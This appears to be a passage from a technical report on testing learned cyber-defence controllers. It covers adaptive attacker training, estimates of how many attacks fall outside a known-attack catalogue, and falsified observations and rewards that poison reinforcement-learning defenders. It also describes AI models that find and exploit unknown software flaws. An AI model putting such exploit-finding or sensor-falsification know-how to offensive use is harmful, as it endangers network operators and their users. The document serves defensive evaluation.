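No training method is guaranteed to find the best response. If the strongest attacker that a tester finds lowers the defender's score by 700 points, exploitability is at least 700, but a better search might find an attacker that lowers it by 1,500.

Trident's own results include such a case. To test the step that repairs faulty programs, Masukawa and colleagues turned it off and trained three more attackers against HMARL3. Two were weaker than the usual version, but HMARL3 scored −1,358 against the third, compared with −850 in the main results. Its penalties against that attacker are about ten times those against the default attacker, instead of six times.

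They also trained a conventional attacker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses one action at a time. It trained for 4 million simulator steps per defender, more than three times as many as Trident used in CAGE 4. The PPO attacker was still far weaker than Trident in CAGE 4, where HMARL4 scored −315 against it, much better than its −941 against the default script. A team that had tested HMARL4 only with the PPO attacker might have concluded that HMARL4 resists adaptive attackers well, when in fact the attacker had trained badly. In CyberWheel, PPO was the stronger attacker, lowering the defender's return to −66, while Trident left it at 36.

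A tester should therefore train attackers with several methods and random seeds, keep the scripted attackers in the comparison, and report each defender's worst result. Running the same training against a defender with a known weakness also helps. If the attacker can't find that weakness, its failure against other defenders is only weak evidence that they are secure.

The attacker's reward also needs checking. By default, CyberWheel gives the attacker points for attacking a decoy and gives the defender points for luring it there. When Masukawa and colleagues trained with no decoy penalty in the reward, both sides' rewards rose together. The defender was facing an easier opponent, even though the attacker's training curve looked like success. They fixed this by deducting points from the attacker for contact with a decoy.

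### Adding best responses to both sides

The defender can be retrained against a strong attacker once one is found, but the new defender may have a new weakness or may no longer be able to stop the old attackers. The double oracle method deals with this by keeping every policy found so far on both sides.

1. Start with a few attackers and a few defenders.
2. Simulate every pair and record the results in a table.
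3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, a mix of defenders and a mix of attackers such that neither side gains by changing its mix alone.
4. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mix and a new defender against the attackers' mix.
5. Add both to the table and repeat until neither newcomer improves on the current mix.

A mix here means choosing a policy at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each episode. Versions that train the new policies with reinforcement learning are called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

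The scores that Foley and colleagues reported can serve as a first table, with three defenders and two attackers. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, the defender's best mix uses the Meander specialist about 95% of the time and AK about 5%, which gives an average score of −24.4 against either attacker. This mix never uses SR, even though SR has the best score against B-line. The attacker's equilibrium mix is about 92% B-line and 8% Meander.

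Mixing gains little in this table because the Meander specialist alone never averages worse than −24.9. The combined defender that identifies its opponent does better than any mix, scoring −17.6 or above, because it reacts to what it sees during the episode. If it were added to the table, the equilibrium would use it alone. The next attacker would then train against it and could learn to exploit the defender's fourth-step decision.

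The computation this method needs grows quickly. With n policies on each side there are n² pairs to simulate, and each round adds 2n + 1 more. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) say in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* that simulating these pairs takes most of the computation, but that depends on the defender. Masukawa and colleagues tested each CAGE 4 pair for 500 episodes of 500 steps, so a table with 14 policies on each side would take 49 million steps per run. Training their GNN defender once took 250 million steps. A designer who has to retrain such a defender from scratch in every round will use more computation on training than on filling in the table.

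Lanier and colleagues reduce the simulation cost by running only some of the pairs and predicting the rest with a model trained on earlier results. Their method favours pairs that the equilibrium seems to use and whose results the model is unsure about, and it adds a few random pairs in case the model is confidently wrong. To check that neither side can gain by changing policy, it is enough to simulate every policy against the opponent's equilibrium policies. If the equilibrium uses s_D of n_D defenders and s_A of n_A attackers, the number of pairs is

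n_D × s_A + n_A × s_D − s_D × s_A

If each side has 21 policies and the equilibrium uses two from each, 80 of the 441 pairs include at least one equilibrium policy. If the equilibrium uses 12 from each, 360 pairs do, so skipping the rest saves little.

They first tested the method on invented games where they could calculate the true exploitability, meaning the most either side could gain by changing policy alone, as a share of the range of possible payoffs. In a game whose equilibrium uses two policies on each side, the method reached 2.4% with a third of the simulation needed to fill the whole table. Filling the table gave 3.6%, a difference that could be chance. In a military allocation game whose equilibrium uses 12 policies on each side, the method reached 8.2%, and filling the table did better at 4.5%. The best competing method with the same budget reached 9.1% in the first game and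 22.2% in the second.

The tests on cyber-defence simulators were much smaller. One used CyGym, with six policies on each side, and the other used a new game about networks of language-model agents, with seven. Most of the pairs were already in the table, leaving 11 to choose from in the first game and 13 in the second. In both games the method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating a single extra pair. But Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability in these games only against the policies in the table. A value near zero means that none of those six or seven attackers would do better, but a newly trained attacker might still do so.

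These games are also not zero-sum, so the attacker's gain and the defender's loss can differ. Low exploitability then means that an attacker would gain little by changing its behaviour. An attacker willing to accept a worse result for itself could still do the defender a lot of harm.

### What the simulator lets the attacker do

Every best response so far is the best only among strategies that use the simulator's actions. In CAGE 4, Trident's attacker chooses from the same nine types of action as the scripted attacker. Its program replaces the parts of the script that choose targets and actions and interpret observations, but the simulator still carries out each action. In CyberWheel, the program decides only which machine to attack next. Trident can combine these actions in new ways, but it can't discover a flaw in the defender's software or phone an employee to ask for a password.

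*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a small restriction can matter. The researchers worked with the US Army Research Laboratory on a learned controller for a security operations centre, where analysts inspect about 1,920 alerts an hour. The controller decides when to call in extra analysts, with a budget of 28,800 extra inspections every two weeks. The attacker tries to overwhelm the centre with extra alerts. A wait of more than four hours is unacceptable.

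The controller had trained only against an attacker that behaved at random. Shah and colleagues then trained a new attacker specifically against it, and let that attacker see the backlog and the controller's remaining budget. With a budget equal to the controller's, the new attacker never pushed the wait past four hours in 500 simulated runs, which is a good result given the controller's limited training.

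Shah and colleagues then loosened an unjustified restriction on the attacker. Analysts come in for at least 15 minutes at a time, so the controller had to add inspections in multiples of 60, but the simulator also made the attacker send alerts in multiples of 60. When alerts could be sent in multiples of 30, a newly trained attacker exhausted the controller's extra inspections and pushed the wait past four hours in 12% of all hours. The controller was the same in both tests, so its earlier success had depended on a restriction that real attackers wouldn't face.

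They fixed the problem by adding episodes with the new attacker to the controller's training, a step borrowed from double oracle. The retrained controller kept the wait below two hours 95% of the time. Further training found no harmful attacker, even with batches as small as a single alert. But someone had to notice the batch rule first, because no amount of training in the original simulator could have revealed it.

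The attacker's budget matters as much as its actions. An attacker with 10% more extra alerts than the controller had extra inspections pushed the wait past four hours in 22% of hours, without needing smaller batches. Shah and colleagues also prove that if analysts work at a constant rate and the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's, a simple rule keeps the backlog under control with high probability. If the attacker has over 4,800 more alerts than the defender has extra inspections, no policy can avoid a backlog close to the unacceptable level. Anyone who claims that a controller withstands adaptive attackers should therefore state the attacker's actions, budget and knowledge of the defender.

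None of these experiments involved a traffic controller like Jarvis-SDN. The noise test by Mudgerikar and colleagues isn't a substitute, because random noise isn't chosen to fool a particular scorer. An adaptive test would need a simulated attacker that sets its own traffic each second, and a simulated server that responds to it. The attacker's reward would have to measure progress as well as evasion, because an attacker that sends nothing is never blocked. For password guessing, the result could be the largest number of guesses per day that any trained attacker gets past the controller while legitimate users keep their promised throughput. A simulator whose only actions are sending rates would never include an attacker who has already bought the password and needs only one login.

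## Estimating what the attack catalogue leaves out

A known-attack score covers only the attacks in the catalogue, so the designer has to combine it with an estimate for everything else. Let w be the share of attacks that are new to the catalogue. The share of all attacks that get past the controller is then

overall miss rate = (1 − w) × (miss rate on known attacks) + w × (miss rate on new attacks)

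The table assumes, for illustration, a controller that misses 1% of known attacks and 40% of new ones. In Zaro's held-out tests, the detectors' average miss rates on unfamiliar attack families ranged from 24% to 77%. The last two columns give the total after the designer improves one of the two rates.

| Share of new attacks (w) | Overall miss rate | Known misses cut to 0.1% | New misses cut to 20% |
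| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.7% |

With these inputs, new attacks account for most of the misses once w is above about 2.4%. At w = 30%, cutting the miss rate on catalogued attacks by a factor of ten lowers the overall miss rate by 0.6 percentage points, while halving the miss rate on new attacks lowers it by 6 points.

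The formula counts every attack equally. At w = 0.05, new attacks are 68% of the misses, but they cause about 95% of the harm from missed attacks if each does ten times as much harm as a known one.

### Evidence on the share of new attacks

Security companies mostly count software flaws rather than attacks on networks, so their figures are only indirect evidence about w. Many of these counts use CVE, a public list that gives each known flaw an identifier and a publication date.

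*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. The total includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. It also counts a flaw that spies used once the same as one that criminals used against thousands of companies.

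Turning the count into a share requires the total number of exploited flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives Google's totals as 127 for 2025 and 141 for the first eight months of 2026, when zero-days averaged 11 a month. Zero-days therefore made up about 71% of exploited flaws in 2025 and 62% in those eight months of 2026.

The security company VulnCheck reports much lower shares. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a share of 23.43% of 495 flaws for the first half of 2026.

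The gap comes largely from the two lists' different totals. VulnCheck's 2025 share amounts to about 256 flaws, nearly three times Google's 90 zero-days, but its list also has far more flaws that attackers began exploiting only later. Some of the 256 were probably public before they had a CVE entry. Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the CVE date is a simplification.

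Figures for the time from disclosure to attack look even less alike:

- Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at an estimated −7 days, meaning a week before the patch. The figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business. In 2018 the mean was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.
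- Garrity measures from the CVE entry to the flaw's appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.
- Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures from publication to the exploited list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5.

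The mean can be −7 days even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Nine flaws exploited three days after the patch and one exploited 97 days before it would give that mean. The two medians differ partly because CISA's list is much shorter. CISA had listed 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its own test machines in early 2026. All of these measures have fallen, though, so the people who maintain a catalogue have less time to record an attack before someone uses it against their controller.

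Kutscher reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. If every other way in is familiar, and attackers use each exploited flaw equally often, then w was roughly between 9% (32% × 29%) and 23% (32% × 71%). With the illustrative miss rates, the controller would miss between 4.5% and 10% of attacks.

Neither assumption is safe. Attackers keep using a flaw long after it stops being new. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited it after the patch. Such reuse lowers w. On the other hand, voice phishing, in which the attacker talks someone into giving access over the phone, began 11% of the intrusions. Security teams know it well, but it counts as new for Jarvis-SDN, whose catalogue consists of floods, password guessing and web attacks.

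The share also varies with the attacker. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware were discovered through zero-day exploitation, about twice the share for all exploited flaws.

The catalogue also leaves out attacks because updating it takes time. An attack remains new to the controller until someone has recorded it and retrained the scorer. Garrity found that in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. If that number includes flaws exploited before publication, a catalogue that runs a month behind would lack roughly 40% of that half-year's newly exploited flaws, rather than 23%.

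An operator can get a more relevant figure by checking, for each of its own past incidents, whether the catalogue contained anything similar on the day it happened. If 6 of the last 40 incidents had no similar entry, the estimate of w is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 30%, and the overall miss rate is between 3.3% and 12.7%. This estimate of w is probably too low, because the review can't include incidents that nobody noticed. If the team notices known attacks twice as often as new ones, the true w is about 26%.

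### New flaws with familiar traffic

A controller like Jarvis-SDN takes traffic as its input, not the flaws that attacks exploit, so a zero-day adds to w only if its traffic is unlike anything in the catalogue.

Many of the flaws are old types. About 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted were memory errors, and in business software attackers often inserted commands into a form or request, a decades-old method. Attackers usually aimed to run their own code on the victim's machine, which Jibunoh and colleagues also found in their review of zero-day records.

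Attackers' actions after the break-in can be even more familiar. In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software within four days of its disclosure. Help Net Security reports that they then gave themselves more privileges, copied data out, and installed known malware and cryptocurrency miners. If the catalogue included mining traffic, a controller might recognise the miners' connections even though the flaw was only days old, but only after the break-in and perhaps after the data had been copied. For an intrusion with several stages, the designer should therefore record which stage the controller stopped, and count a late stop as at least a partial miss.

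### AI systems that find unknown flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and reports either no flaw or a flaw with a working demonstration. Many copies work in parallel, each starting from a different file.

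Mythos Preview reportedly found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On one set of Firefox flaws, an earlier model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Staff with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

One flaw matters particularly for a controller that relies on traffic volume. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. TCP lets a receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD checked whether the end of each range was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker can set the start about 2³¹ bytes away from the real data, which makes a subtraction overflow. OpenBSD then deletes the last item in a list and tries to attach a new item to it, and the machine crashes.

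This attack belongs to the "denial of service" family by its effect, but it should need only a handful of small packets, whereas a flood relies on volume. Its packet and byte counts would look like those of a short, ordinary connection. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost under $20,000.

Attackers have begun to use AI in this way too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Google may have stopped the criminals before they could use it. The exploit bypasses the second step of a two-step login on a web administration tool but still requires a valid password, so a traffic controller probably couldn't distinguish the attack from someone logging in.

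AI can also bring old ideas back into use. In October 2026, security teams working with new AI models reported serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that people had known about this type of flaw for decades but considered it too hard to exploit. OpenAI, whose model was among those used, expects similar findings to increase sharply in the coming months.

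It doesn't follow that w will rise. Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview to turn published flaws into exploits, and Google's researchers think most of the recent growth in exploitation comes from flaws that were already public. In Google's data, zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, but their share of exploited flaws fell. VulnCheck's share fell as well. An operator should therefore track the expected number of successful attacks as well as the rate:

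successful attacks per month = (attacks per month) × (overall miss rate)

Suppose an operator faces 100 attacks a month, 30 of them new. With the illustrative miss rates, about 12.7 succeed. If known attacks then triple to 210 and new ones double to 60, the share of attacks that are new, w, falls from 30% to 22%, but the number that succeed rises to about 26.

Defenders gain from the same models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 severe flaws found by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find in a previous version. Each flaw a vendor repairs before an attacker finds it removes one source of new attacks.

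Repairs have been much slower than discovery. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says that its disclosure period was still at an early stage and that it probably missed some patches.

Outsiders doubt the larger claims. The security writer Bruce Schneier (in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Garrity matched 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. He calls the impact so far "real but modest".

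His data ends in June 2026, before the PHP flaws, and exploitation often comes to light months after a flaw is published. The data is good evidence that AI-found flaws had not transformed attacks by mid-2026, but weak evidence about the following year. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage at first, but expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. A designer can allow for both possibilities by calculating the overall miss rate at several values of w.

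### How blocking known attacks raises w

The controller itself affects w. Once attackers learn that it blocks 99% of the attacks in the catalogue, they have a reason to use something else. Suppose a share r of those who would have used a known attack switch to a new one:

new w = w + r × (1 − w)

With w at 0.05 and r at 0.25, w rises to about 0.29. The overall miss rate rises from 3% to about 12%, although the controller is no worse at stopping either kind of attack. If everyone switches, the miss rate is 40%. An attacker who tries a known attack first and then a new one has about a 41% chance of getting through, assuming the two results are independent.

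Past intrusions show signs of such switching. Email phishing began 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Kutscher links the fall to better automated controls and describes attackers moving to phone calls. Zero-days in web browsers also fell to historical lows as browsers became harder to attack, while attackers exploited more flaws in operating systems. Charrier and colleagues caution that attackers have become better at hiding, so the fall in browser attacks may partly be due to fewer being detected.

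These trends fit the idea that attackers move away from what defenders block, but they don't prove it, since prices, tools and targets changed over the same years. They also concern defences that millions of people use. Attackers may never study a controller that protects one company, though they would have good reason to study one that is widely sold. Either way, an estimate of w made before the controller went into use may not hold afterwards, so the designer should repeat it.

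### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

k-zero-day safety avoids estimating w altogether. It assumes that any program might contain an unknown flaw and counts how many different ones an attacker would need to reach a given target:

k = the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws on any path to the target

Known, unpatched flaws are not counted. A flaw in a program that runs on several machines counts once, because the same exploit works on all of them.

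Suppose an attacker on the internet wants a company's payroll database, and there are two routes:

1. The attacker breaks into the remote-access gateway and then the database server, which takes two different flaws.
2. The attacker goes through the web server, then the file server, then the database server. All three run the same administration program, so one flaw in that program opens all of them.

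Here k is 1, even though the second route has three steps. If the company installs a different administration program on each server, the second route needs three flaws, and k rises to 2 because of the gateway. If someone then publishes a flaw in the gateway and the company doesn't patch it, k falls back to 1.

The measure doesn't require recordings or a guess about which attack comes next. It also improves when the whole network doesn't depend on a single program, a factor that known-attack scores leave out.

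Its main weakness is that it counts every unknown flaw equally. A flaw in a thoroughly tested operating system adds as much to k as one in a hobbyist's WordPress plugin, even though Garrity found that a third of newly exploited flaws were in content management systems such as WordPress, many of them in plugins.

How reassuring a high k is also depends on how rare unknown flaws are. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of holding a flaw for each program, the chance of holding flaws for three particular programs is 0.1%. If AI raises the 10% to 50%, that chance rises to 12.5%, which is 125 times as high. Mythos Preview has already combined four flaws in a single browser exploit. The flaws were all on one machine rather than spread across a network, but the exploit suggests that needing several flaws is less of an obstacle than it was.

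Some attackers don't need to exploit a flaw. Attackers used stolen credentials to begin 9% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, according to SecurityWeek. If someone with a valid payroll account gives away the password over the phone, an attacker can get the data regardless of the value of k.

Like other attack-path measures, k is a tool for network designers and doesn't belong in the reward of a controller that sets traffic rates.

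### Harms that no attack recording scores

Both w and k concern outside attacks on a network's machines. The known-attack score would omit other harms even if no attacker ever found another flaw.

Data theft can look like normal traffic. Attackers increasingly steal the tokens that keep people logged in to online services, then use those services as the real users would. Kutscher puts the median time to detect an espionage intrusion at 122 days. An intruder who copies 50 megabytes a day, about as much as a short video call, would have 6.1 gigabytes by then. Some intruders use a router's own packet-capture function to read passwords as they pass, which avoids suspicious flows between machines.

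This kind of theft also tends to leave no recording to add to a catalogue. Attackers using BRICKSTORM, malware installed on network devices, stayed in their victims' systems for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. By the time someone notices, the evidence of how the attackers got in has been deleted.

**Insiders.** An employee who downloads the customer database before leaving may produce the same traffic as one who downloads it for a report. The two downloads differ in permission and purpose, which flow counters don't record. In Mandiant's cases, North Korean IT workers whom companies had hired without knowing who they were went undetected for a median of 122 days.

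Misconfiguration can do serious damage before any attack begins, as when someone leaves a file store open to the internet. Ransomware groups have used badly configured certificate settings to create their own administrator accounts. A recording of such an attack would show the scorer what the intruders' traffic looked like, but a controller that blocked similar traffic would leave the settings unchanged.

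A score that counts only the attacks stopped leaves out disruption to legitimate users, including disruption that an attacker causes deliberately. An attacker could forge packets that appear to come from a hospital's address and lead the controller to block the hospital, which the score would count as a stopped attack. Defenders also sometimes choose to disrupt legitimate users for the sake of security. Mother Jones reports that some governments in Europe and Canada took websites down to install PHP fixes.

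### Attacks on the controller's observations and rewards

With a recorded attack, the scorer receives the counts that the recording equipment measured. On a live network, an attacker may be able to falsify those counts. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) is an early test of such falsification against learned defenders that keep training while in use. On its 32-node network, the two defenders normally preserved 21 and 20 nodes.

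The researchers first let the attacker flip the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, so that some good actions looked bad and some bad ones looked good. The attacker chose the flips that most increased the defender's training error. The defender took longer to learn but still found the best actions.

False observations did far more damage. At each training step, the attacker made one healthy node look compromised and one compromised node look healthy, choosing the pair that would most discourage the defender's best action. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for one defender and from 20 to 4.9 for the other.

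That version unrealistically let the attacker inspect the defender's model and falsify any node, but the attack still worked under tighter restrictions. When the attacker could use only two nodes for each kind of false reading, the defenders preserved on average less than half as many nodes as they did without an attack. An attacker who couldn't see the defender's model and planned the attack on a substitute did almost as well. The attack also worked, though less well, when the restricted attackers could falsify only the first three steps of each episode.

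The researchers tried one remedy, adding 5% to positive rewards for actions the defender had chosen deliberately rather than at random. This made training much less vulnerable to one version of the attack. They call the result preliminary and had not tested the remedy against an attacker who knew about it.

Jarvis-SDN might be more exposed in one respect, because the same four counters supply both the controller's observations and the scorer's estimate of security, whereas rewards and observations were separate targets in the 2018 study. An attacker who controls a switch would falsify both the observations and the security estimate by reporting 20 packets instead of 20,000. If the controller continues to learn on the live network, it would then be rewarded for letting the flow through.

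Attackers have already gained this kind of access. Kutscher describes espionage groups installing malware directly on routers and other network devices, which usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. Attackers also target AI software. Garrity lists 28 flaws in AI products that were newly exploited in the first half of 2026, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group describes intruders trying to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a network. None of these cases involved a learned network controller, but such a controller depends on both network devices and AI software.

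A designer can test how the controller handles false readings by replaying the catalogue with altered counters. The simulated traffic stays the same, but the controller receives the counts of a benign flow, and the designer measures how many malicious bytes reach the server. On a live network, the operator can compare the switch's counts with the server's own. If the switch reports 2 megabytes for a flow and the server received 10, the controller should stop relying on that switch until someone inspects it.
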